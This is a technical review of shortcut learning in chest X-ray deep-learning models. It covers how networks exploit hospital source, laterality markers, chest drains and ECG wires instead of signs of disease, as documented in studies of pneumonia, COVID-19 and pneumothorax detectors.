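# Shortcut learning in chest X-ray models, and anatomical masking and augmentation as remedies

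## What is a shortcut in a chest X-ray model?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model reaches correct answers by means that have little to do with its task. In medical imaging, the usual case is a neural network that separates sick patients from healthy ones partly by things that happen to accompany the disease in its training images, such as a tube, a printed letter or the grain of a particular scanner. The network scores well on similar images and badly on images without these features. Researchers also call this spurious correlation, confounding or Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) treats these terms as synonyms.

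Some remedies alter regions of the image. Developers remove everything except the lungs, or change the area around them during training so that it no longer predicts the disease. How much this can help depends on which cues the network was using, and those cues depend on what a chest X-ray contains.

### What is on the image

A chest X-ray shows how much of the X-ray beam each part of the chest absorbs. Air absorbs little, so the lungs look dark. Bone, muscle and fluid absorb more, so they look paler. The ribs cross the lungs, and the heart appears as a pale shape between them. The diaphragm, the muscle beneath the lungs, forms a pale dome under each one. Disease changes this pattern. Pneumonia whitens part of a lung. A pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, usually whitens its base. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the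 only visible sign may be a thin line near the edge of the chest.

A chest X-ray image shows more than the patient's anatomy. Staff place a laterality marker, usually the letter L or R, to show the patient's side. Many machines also write text into the pixels. In *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe text that gives the orientation, the patient's position, the time and sometimes the ward ("MICU", a medical intensive care unit). They covered identifying text with black boxes to protect privacy, so the images now contain those boxes too. Borders vary because operators crop the image to the area of interest. Some images also show tubes, wires and pacemakers.

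Images also differ in projection, the direction of the beam. In a PA (postero-anterior) image, the beam enters through the back, and the patient normally stands with the chest against the detector. In an AP (antero-posterior) image, it enters from the front, which suits a mobile machine and a patient in bed. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in an AP image it is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) warns that a model trained on too few AP images may mistake this larger shadow for cardiomegaly, an actual enlargement of the heart. An effusion, or collection of fluid, settles with a curved upper edge when the patient is standing but spreads into a general haze when the patient is lying down. Projection also indicates how ill the patient is likely to be, because patients who can stand are usually imaged standing.

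### Labels, training and datasets

Most chest X-ray models are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify images by combining small local patterns. A CNN takes in an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each disease. During training, a loss function measures how far these numbers are from the correct labels, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. This repeats over many thousands of images.

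Hand-labelling so many images would take too long, so the labels mostly come from radiologists' existing reports. For *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that searches each report for mentions of 14 observations, classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per observation. For example, "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" becomes two negative labels. A positive pneumonia label records that pneumonia is present but not where it is, so the label doesn't restrict the network to the lungs.

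Four public datasets recur in the research. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) built the first version of ChestX-ray14 in *ChestX-ray8*. The other three datasets come from the groups just named.

| Dataset | Source | Years | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health, United States | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 |
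| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain | 2009–2017 | about 160,900 | about 67,000 |

Chest X-ray datasets are records of ordinary care, so they reflect each hospital's practices. In CheXpert, 56% of the training studies have a positive label for support devices. In MIMIC-CXR, about a third of the images come from portable AP examinations.

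### Two kinds of test

The standard metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A model with an AUROC below 0.5 ranks healthy images above diseased ones more often than the reverse.

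The meaning of an AUROC depends on the test images. An internal test uses held-back images from the same source as the training data, while an external test uses images from another hospital or dataset. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained CNNs to detect pneumothorax on 24,000 CheXpert images. The average AUROC was 0.81 on other CheXpert images but 0.74 on images from ChestX-ray14. Such drops are common and do not by themselves prove that a model uses a shortcut, because the second hospital may also have different patients, equipment or labelling habits.

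### Shortcuts and overfitting

The usual definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which classifies the rules a network might learn by the data they work on. An overfitting rule works on the training images but fails on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data.

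Their toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars are at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to classify by position, so it does very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes move. Position and shape fit the training pictures equally well, so the training data didn't indicate which one the designers intended the network to use.

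In a chest X-ray model, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and may fail elsewhere. Overfitting shows up in an internal test, and more images from the same source tend to reduce it. But an internal test doesn't reveal a shortcut, because the held-back images contain the same association, and training on more images from the same hospital only reinforces it. According to Geirhos and colleagues, even very large and varied datasets usually keep systematic biases of this sort. An external test can also miss a shortcut if the second hospital has the same practices as the first. For example, doctors insert chest drains to treat a pneumothorax, so drains are likely to accompany that diagnosis almost anywhere.

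### Why training favours the marker

Suppose a hospital's portable X-ray machines use a different style of laterality marker from its fixed machines. Sicker patients get portable X-rays, so the marker reflects the care setting, which *RoentMod* (2025) also describes as a route to shortcuts. In a sample of 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy images, suppose the portable-style marker appears on 750 of the diseased images and 250 of the healthy ones. A rule that labels images with this marker diseased and all others healthy correctly classifies 750 images in each group, giving an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 0.75. A fresh sample from the same hospital gives the same result. At a hospital where the association is reversed, the rule correctly classifies only 250 images in each group, and its accuracy is 25%.

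Training favors this rule because it lowers the loss. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With no information, the best a network can do is output 0.5 every time, for an average loss of 0.693. If it outputs 0.75 when the marker is present and 0.25 when it is absent, the loss falls to 0.562. The loss does not depend on whether the network based its output on a letter or a lesion. At the reversed hospital, the same outputs produce a loss of 1.11, which is higher than the 0.693 it would get by ignoring the image.

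The example can be extended with a real sign of disease that is independent of the marker among diseased images and among healthy ones. Suppose the sign is faint, and the network detects it on 60% of diseased images and wrongly on 40% of healthy ones. An image with the marker but no detected sign then still has a two-in-three chance of being diseased, so the best combination of the two cues follows the marker whenever they conflict. The network makes the same yes-or-no decisions as it would without the sign, and at the reversed hospital it is right 25% of the time, although the sign alone would have given 60%. If the sign is clear, with rates of 90% and 10%, the same image has only a one-in-four chance of disease, and the sign determines every decision. The marker still lowers the loss a little, from 0.325 to 0.277, so the network keeps some weight on it.

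Signs of disease on chest X-rays are often faint. Wang and colleagues point out that they can be very small on an image of about 2,000 by 3,000 pixels. Irvin and colleagues fed their network images of 320 by 320 pixels, on which a thin line is unlikely to stand out.

Real networks can rely on an easy cue more heavily than they would if they made the best use of their training data. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated artificial data with two cues, made one stronger in the input but less reliable, and compared trained networks with the statistically best classifier. The networks favored the less reliable cue when it was sufficiently more available than the other. Linear models showed little of this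 bias, but networks with a single hidden layer and a standard nonlinearity showed it, and deeper networks showed more.

The same thing happened with simple pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where a standard CNN relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. These are toy data, so applying the result to radiology is an inference. A marker on an X-ray is small, but it is bright, sharp-edged and nearly identical from one image to the next, which probably makes it easier to extract than a patch of haze behind the ribs. If so, a network may rely on the marker even when the disease sign is the better predictor.

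### Localised and diffuse cues

Some cues, such as a marker, a drain or a black box, occupy one part of the image, while others, such as detector noise, contrast settings and a manufacturer's image processing, affect all of it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) call these two kinds localised and diffuse. They added both to CheXpert images to see how they would affect a CNN's detection of pneumothorax. The localised cue was a small square in a fixed or random position, and the diffuse cue was weak random noise over every pixel.

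They measured the gap in sensitivity, the share of diseased images that the network catches, between images where the cue agreed with the training pattern and images where it did not. When prevalence, their measure of how closely the cue follows the label, was 75%, the gap was 0.45 for noise, 0.39 for the fixed square and 0.20 for the moving one. For a network trained on clean images, the gaps were 0.13, 0.02 and 0.02. The 0.13 reflects the damage that noise does to the picture, so the shortcut does not account for all of the 0.45.

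When the planted cue matched the label perfectly during training, the network also did worse on images without the cue. On an external test with MIMIC-CXR images, the AUROC was 0.74 after training on clean data, 0.69 with the moving square, 0.55 with the fixed square, and 0.46 with noise, which is slightly worse than guessing. When noise alone is enough to predict the training labels, training does little to make a network learn what a pneumothorax looks like.

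The two kinds of cue pose very different problems for remedies that work on regions of the image. Blanking everything outside the lungs removes a letter in the corner, but it leaves the noise inside the lungs and any section of tubing that crosses them.

Real cues are harder to sort. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) studied a localised cue that they could erase, the text on the image. They trained a network to recognise an image's projection, and its accuracy fell significantly when they removed the text from the test images, whereas networks trained on text-free images did well. Diffuse cues are harder to test. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) found shortcut signals spread over many parts of the image in models trained on CheXpert to detect pleural effusion, though effusions themselves vary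 in position and could produce some of that spread.

Sometimes both kinds of cue appear in the same images. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) used PadChest training images split almost equally between two makers' machines, but 219 of the 248 images with a pneumothorax came from the Philips machines. The other maker's images have their own noise pattern and an "R" in the corner. A network could use either to tell the machines apart. Pedersen and colleagues examined how the network's confidence built up through its layers, but could not tell from this which kind of cue was responsible.

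## How do models come to recognise the hospital instead of the disease?

In the PadChest sample that Pedersen and colleagues studied, most of the pneumothorax images came from one manufacturer's machines, so a network could have predicted the disease partly by recognising the machine. Similarly, if pneumonia is common in one hospital's images and rare in another's, a network trained on both can lower its loss by recognising the hospital. This requires only that disease rates differ between sources and that the source is easy to recognise, and both are usually true of chest X-ray collections.

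### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs to detect pneumonia and tested them at hospitals that had supplied no training images. They knew of no earlier study that had done this in radiology. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the source of ChestX-ray14; Mount Sinai Hospital in New York; and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table shows each model's AUROC for pneumonia.

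| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

On the pooled test, the model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931, far above the other two. But on each hospital's images taken separately, it did about as well as the model trained on that hospital alone. Its advantage probably came from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a positive pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. Most pairs of a diseased and a healthy image in the pooled test therefore consist of a diseased Mount Sinai image and a healthy NIH image, and a model ranks all of those pairs correctly if it scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. When Zech and colleagues ranked the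 images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the pixels, the AUROC was 0.861.

The jointly trained model scored 0.815 at Indiana, still the highest of the three models, so pooling the data did no visible harm there. But the pooled internal test had overestimated its performance. The Indiana scores are also imprecise, because only 39 images there had a positive pneumonia label.

Some of the difference in pneumonia rates was real, since most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Differences in labelling also contributed. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. These differences in labelling may also account for part of the drop in performance between hospitals.

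### How easily a network recognises the source

Zech and colleagues trained a CNN to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians use as laterality markers had a strong influence, but the network didn't need them. When the team divided the network's final feature map into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. This is only weak evidence that hospital-specific cues are spread across the image, because each region in the last layer of a deep CNN also carries information from the pixels around it.

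Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, ran a stricter test by training CNNs on only the centre of images from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. With the central 128 by 128 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, the network identified the source dataset 99.4% of the time. With only the central 8 by 8 pixels, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and it separated MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from the other two datasets with 99.6% accuracy. A patch that small lies far from any border or corner marker, so the cue must extend into the body and be diffuse, such as the image processing or compression that Zech and colleagues suspected.

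Networks also learn this information without being trained to. Compton and colleagues took CNNs trained only to detect a disease and fitted a linear classifier to their internal features. The classifier distinguished hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals whose images were absent from the CNN's training data. The same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. A network can encode the hospital without using it for the diagnosis, but the information is there to use if doing so lowers the training loss.

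A model can also learn to tell apart images from different departments of the same hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a CNN to distinguish portable images taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department. It classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set correctly. The team inspected the images by hand and found that the wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the archive stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%). A model that a hospital trains purely for its own use can therefore still learn a shortcut.

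### Changing the prevalence and nothing else

Zech and colleagues then varied how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, pooled internal test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
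| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two hospitals had equal disease rates, the internal and external scores almost matched. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the external score fell. Sorting images by hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.50 with equal rates, 0.71 with rates of 9% and 1%, and 0.76 with rates of 9.9% and 0.1%. The trained models scored higher than this, so they must have combined the hospital with other information.

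The growing gap between the two tests is well supported, but the decline at Indiana is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The interval was 0.645–0.819 with equal rates and 0.552–0.730 in the most extreme Mount Sinai set.

### COVID-19 images from separate sources

In early 2020, researchers trying to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had very few positive images. Many took positives from new online collections and negatives from older public datasets. A model can predict every label in such a dataset by recognising each image's source. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes this as close to "worst-case confounding".

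The sources were often easy to distinguish. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that many commonly used COVID-19 images came from PDFs of research papers, after unknown processing and a loss of resolution. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) examined COVIDx, a popular combined dataset. One of its sources had disk-shaped markers on its COVID-19 images. Another mixed children's X-rays with adults' and supplied images of 299 by 299 pixels, while a third supplied images of 1,024 by 1,024. Developers resize images to a common size before training, and an enlarged image is smoother than a shrunken one, so this probably adds a cue spread across the whole image. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) found that a network could still distinguish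 the sources, with AUROCs of at least 0.92, when the centre of every image was blacked out.

Mixing images from different sources was widespread. Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images*, reviewed 19 COVID-19 datasets and listed careless mixing of sources among their problems. COVID-Net, which DeGrave and colleagues cite among the models trained on mixed sources, is ranked as the most cited in *Mapping COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research in Medical Imaging* (2026), with 3,605 citations. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026) warns that datasets for other diseases have the same fault.

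DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical COVID-19 detector to see what it had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images from an online collection of published figures with negatives from ChestX-ray14. Their second combined negatives from PadChest with positives from the newer BIMCV-COVID-19+, both collected in the Valencia region of Spain. They trained models on each dataset and used the other as the external test. *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* (Pedrosa, Aresta and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on the internal test and 0.76 on the external one, losing about half of its lead over random guessing.

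DeGrave and colleagues expected models trained on the Spanish dataset to generalise better because its images came from a single region, but these models also scored well on internal test images and poorly on external ones. The negative images, from PadChest, came from one hospital before the pandemic, while the positive images came from several hospitals during it, so the two classes still had different origins.

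They also tested other explanations for the drop. A smaller CNN and a logistic regression showed the same gap, so the network's complexity was probably not the cause. Published images may also show unusually obvious disease, whereas many patients with a positive laboratory test have normal lungs. But the gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

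More recent architectures have a similar weakness. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use components called attention heads to control how much each patch draws on the others. In a standard model, one head focused on the corners, where annotations usually appear, in 62% of 200 COVID-19 images and 79% of 200 images from ChestX-ray14. Two other transformers also had such heads. This attention does not by itself prove that the annotations changed the diagnosis.

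### What the COVID-19 detectors used

DeGrave and colleagues first looked for the cues using attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output. Their method, Expected Gradients, gradually blends a reference X-ray into the image under study and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. It then averages the result over many reference images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted laterality markers, arrows, the corners and edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these other features to look for COVID-19.

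They then trained a CycleGAN, in which one network edits COVID-negative images to look positive and a second does the reverse. Two further networks are trained to tell the edited images from real ones, which pushes the edits towards whatever distinguishes the two sets. Training also penalises the editing networks if an image edited one way and then back doesn't match the original, so they tend to leave everything else unchanged. The edits made the lungs paler or darker, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The detectors usually assigned an edited image to the opposite class. Because the edits changed several features at once, this result could not show how much any one of them mattered.

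The team swapped the laterality markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image by hand and measured the change in the log-odds that the model assigned to COVID-19. The negative image's log-odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's fell by 5.63, which divides them by about 280. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the positive image's log-odds as much as the marker swap did, and that only four raised the negative image's log-odds by more.

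The second edit concerned the patient's position. The shoulders and collarbones tended to lie at the top border in the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. When the team moved this region to the top corners of a negative image, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners had a larger effect. These results come from individual images, so they show that the model responded to the cues but not how much the cues usually affected its predictions.

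DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, he and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. The hospital then no longer determines the label, but it still helps predict the label if disease rates differ between hospitals.

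### When a second hospital makes the model worse

Compton and colleagues tested how much damage this weaker link does, using the four large public datasets and nine labels, such as pneumonia and effusion. For each label, they trained one model on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital. They then tested both models on new images from both hospitals. The second model seemed likely to do better because it had more training data, including images from both test hospitals.

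They judged the models by worst-group accuracy, the lowest of a model's accuracies on four groups of test images: the diseased and non-diseased images from each hospital. This measure exposes poor performance on one group that an average could hide. Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. When they kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%.

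A model can learn to use the hospital as a shortcut for pleural effusion because about 40% of CheXpert images are labelled positive for it, against 6% in PadChest. A model that leans towards effusion whenever an image looks like CheXpert will do better on CheXpert patients with an effusion and PadChest patients without one, and worse on the rest. Compton and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 47 comparisons where performance had fallen. In 37 of them, accuracy had risen for the images that the hospital shortcut classifies correctly and fallen for those it misclassifies.

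Part of the loss may have a simpler cause. Adding data from a hospital where a disease is rare lowers the disease's overall rate in the training data, which tends to lower the model's output for every image. More diseased images then fall below the cut-off, even if the network ignores the hospital. Performance suffered most when the disease was much rarer in the added dataset, which fits both explanations.

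Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly, but it rarely helped with pneumonia and often made the results considerably worse. Cardiomegaly was easier to detect, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.36 against 0.16 for pneumonia. This fits the idea that a network relies more on an easy cue when the real sign is faint, although labelling differences between the hospitals could also contribute.

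One remedy is to discard healthy images from one hospital until both have the same disease rate. In the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had made the model worse, this balancing improved the two-hospital model 45 times, but only 33 of those models beat the one trained on a single hospital. Where the second hospital's data had already helped, balancing made the model worse in 26 of 61 comparisons, probably because it discarded data. Balancing also has a theoretical limit, because it removes the link between hospital and disease across the whole dataset, but the link can remain among images that look alike.

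### Why one good external result does not exclude a shortcut

A developer who tested Zech and colleagues' two single-hospital models only at Indiana would have seen no problem, because neither did significantly worse there than on its own hospital's images. But each did significantly worse at the other's hospital.

Pedrosa and colleagues found an even wider spread when they trained a COVID-19 detector on a mixture of public sources, repeating the training five times on different portions of the data. The AUROC was about 0.99 internally, but externally it was 0.74–0.84 on images from a hospital in Granada, 0.64–0.66 on the Valencia images, and 0.55–0.63 at a hospital in Portugal. The Portuguese set included everyone with a suspected infection, many of them probably at an early stage. Radiologists also missed more cases there, so the low score partly reflects harder images.

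The same thing happens with other diseases. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of CNN on each of the four large datasets, using only PA images and six labels. One CNN trained on ChestX-ray14 had an average AUROC of 0.913 on its own test images and 0.895 on PadChest, but only 0.510 on CheXpert and 0.506 on MIMIC-CXR, barely better than guessing. These drops are much steeper than those Zech and colleagues found. Scores also varied widely between architectures, from 0.54 to 0.88 for models trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, so any single figure is weak evidence.

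Other cues besides chest drains can carry over to a second hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both of their datasets. The study also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the projection about as well at new hospitals as on the original images. If either correlates with the disease in both places, it raises the external score as well as the internal one. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but this is a judgement, because they did not measure how much each cue contributed to the external AUROC of 0.76.

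Portable scanners could have the same effect. Zech and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a higher risk of pneumonia to any portable image. It could score well across hospitals but would be of little use to a doctor, who already knows the patient was too ill to leave the bed.

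## How much do drains, wires and other devices contribute to a diagnosis?

Chest drains raise the same problem as portable scanners. In the usual example, a model can score well at detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by recognising chest drains, but doctors already know which patients have a drain.

### Why the drain comes after the diagnosis

A pneumothorax can arise spontaneously or follow an injury, an infection or a medical procedure. Some forms end in respiratory failure and cardiovascular collapse if untreated, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. Doctors may observe the patient, operate, or insert a chest drain (also called a chest tube). This flexible plastic tube passes through the chest wall into the pleural space, the thin gap between the wall and the lung, and lets the trapped air out.

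Patients with a drain usually have further X-rays to check on it. If some air remains, the report still mentions a pneumothorax and the image gets a positive label. Images of treated cases can therefore outnumber those of untreated ones in a hospital's archive. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) studied X-rays from a Munich hospital, taken with patients lying on their backs, and found tubes in 75% of 677 images with a pneumothorax on one side and in 13% of 2,302 images without a pneumothorax.

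A model that relies on the drain will do worst on untreated patients, the ones who most need a diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

### Accuracy with and without drains

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a reproduction of CheXNet, a CNN trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist on the team reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and 80% did. The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

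The 80% may be too high for the dataset as a whole. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two team members without medical training labeled 3,543 other pneumothorax images from ChestX-ray14 for drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports that, by these labels, drains appear in 49.5% of the men's images and 42.8% of the women's. The overall AUROC also points to a lower share. If all three AUROCs used the same images without pneumothorax for comparison, the overall one is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of cases, and a value of 0.87 would require drains in about 59% of cases.

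Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) also found this gap in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*. They ran CheXNet on a test set with labels settled by radiologists, and its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.914 with tubes and 0.816 without. Only 39 of the 195 pneumothorax cases had no tube, so the lower figure is imprecise.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their CheXpert models, trained on samples of 4,000 to 24,000 images, with pneumothorax in half of each sample. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned from published guides what drains look like, then independently labelled the CheXpert test images. They discussed their disagreements and discarded the images they could not agree on. For ChestX-ray14, the team used Oakden-Rayner's labels. Each test below uses 300 pneumothorax images and 300 images that show neither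 a pneumothorax nor a drain.

| Test images | Training images | AUROC, cases with drains | AUROC, cases without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 4,000 | 0.802 | 0.698 |
| CheXpert | 24,000 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 4,000 | 0.753 | 0.582 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 24,000 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

Training on six times as much data improved every score but only slightly narrowed the gap between cases with and without drains. The gap was also about twice as wide on the external test as on the internal one. With 24,000 training images, the AUROC for cases with drains on the external test (0.811) was higher than the AUROC for cases without drains on the internal test (0.767), so an external test on mostly treated patients would not have revealed the model's weaker performance on cases without drains.

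Non-expert labels may be a weakness here, but probably not a serious one. Cheplygina and colleagues trained a drain detector on their own non-expert labels, and its AUROC was 0.92 against those labels and 0.90–0.93 against a radiologist's.

### Drains in patients without a pneumothorax

A model could perform better on cases with a drain without using the drain itself, because doctors might insert drains mainly for large pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. The Munich data count against this explanation, at least at that hospital. Rueckel and colleagues found that the distance between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm in 40% of the cases with a drain and 41% of those without. One of their prototype models nevertheless had an AUROC of 0.767 for cases with a drain and 0.601 for cases without.

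They then varied the comparison images too. With tubes in all the pneumothorax images and none of the others, the same model's AUROC rose as high as 0.856. When only the patients without a pneumothorax had tubes, the model did no better than guessing at separating the two groups, whatever the size of the pneumothorax. A model that relied only on tubes would have ranked almost every pair wrongly, giving an AUROC near zero. The result therefore suggests that the model did detect some disease, but that the tubes cancelled out the effect on its predictions.

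A later prototype had higher AUROCs, 0.892 on images with tubes and 0.831 on images without. Its training images included an outline of every pneumothorax to show the network where the disease was. But the developers had also added images from several more hospitals, which may explain part of the improvement.

Some false alarms could also occur because tubes resemble the edge of a collapsed lung. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists tubes, skin folds and rib edges as common sources of false positives. All of these form thin lines, as does the edge of a collapsed lung. A network might mistake a tube for that edge even if tubes and pneumothorax were unrelated in its training data, so balancing the data would do less to correct this kind of error.

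### Drains, ECG wires and the gap between men and women

Olesen and colleagues came to consider drains while investigating why chest X-ray models were more accurate for one sex than the other. Earlier studies had found this gap even after training on equal numbers of men and women, and nobody had explained it. The team used slice discovery, a method that groups images by a network's internal features and picks out groups, or slices, on which the network does unusually badly. The researchers do not need to know beforehand what the images in a slice have in common.

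They trained CNNs on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, took the features that feed each network's final layer, and compressed them to 128 numbers per image. They clustered the diseased and healthy images separately and ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's output and the correct label of 0 or 1. They then compared the best and worst clusters.

For pneumothorax, the clusters differed in how many images showed a drain. The model also gave higher scores to images with drains, in both datasets and for both sexes, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. In CheXpert, about half of the pneumothorax images showed a drain for both men and women. Among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men but only 14.7% of the women had a drain, so a model that relies on drains would raise more false alarms for men.

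On CheXpert test images with these natural proportions, the AUROC differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). When the team gave both sexes the same share of drains, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). Drains therefore probably explain much of the gap, though a difference can be real without reaching significance. They may not explain all of it, because Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found generally higher AUROCs for women even on test sets where either all or none of the pneumothorax patients had drains and no other patients did.

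Olesen and colleagues repeated the analysis for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. Looking through the best and worst clusters, they noticed that ECG wires, which connect electrodes on the chest to a heart monitor, were much more common in some than in others. They checked 100 images from each:

| Images | Share with ECG wires, worst cluster | Share with ECG wires, best cluster |
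|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

A network that used wires as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern. But patients on a heart monitor are often in bed, so the network could be using something else that bedside images share, such as the projection. Olesen and colleagues suggest that ECG wires may also explain the gap between men and women for atelectasis. They did not test this by balancing the data for wires, as they had for drains, so the evidence is much weaker than it is for drains.

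### Models trained on images and text together

The models discussed so far learned from images and disease labels. Another family, named after the model CLIP, learns from images and radiology reports. One network encodes the image, another encodes the text, and training brings the two encodings closer when the image and text match. Such a model can make a diagnosis without further training by comparing an X-ray with short phrases, such as "Chest pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings", and picking the closest match.

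Models trained on reports may be no less prone to shortcuts, even though a report contains much more information than a single label. Reports also mention devices, and CheXpert's label for devices comes from these mentions. Training on reports therefore directly encourages the image network to represent drains.

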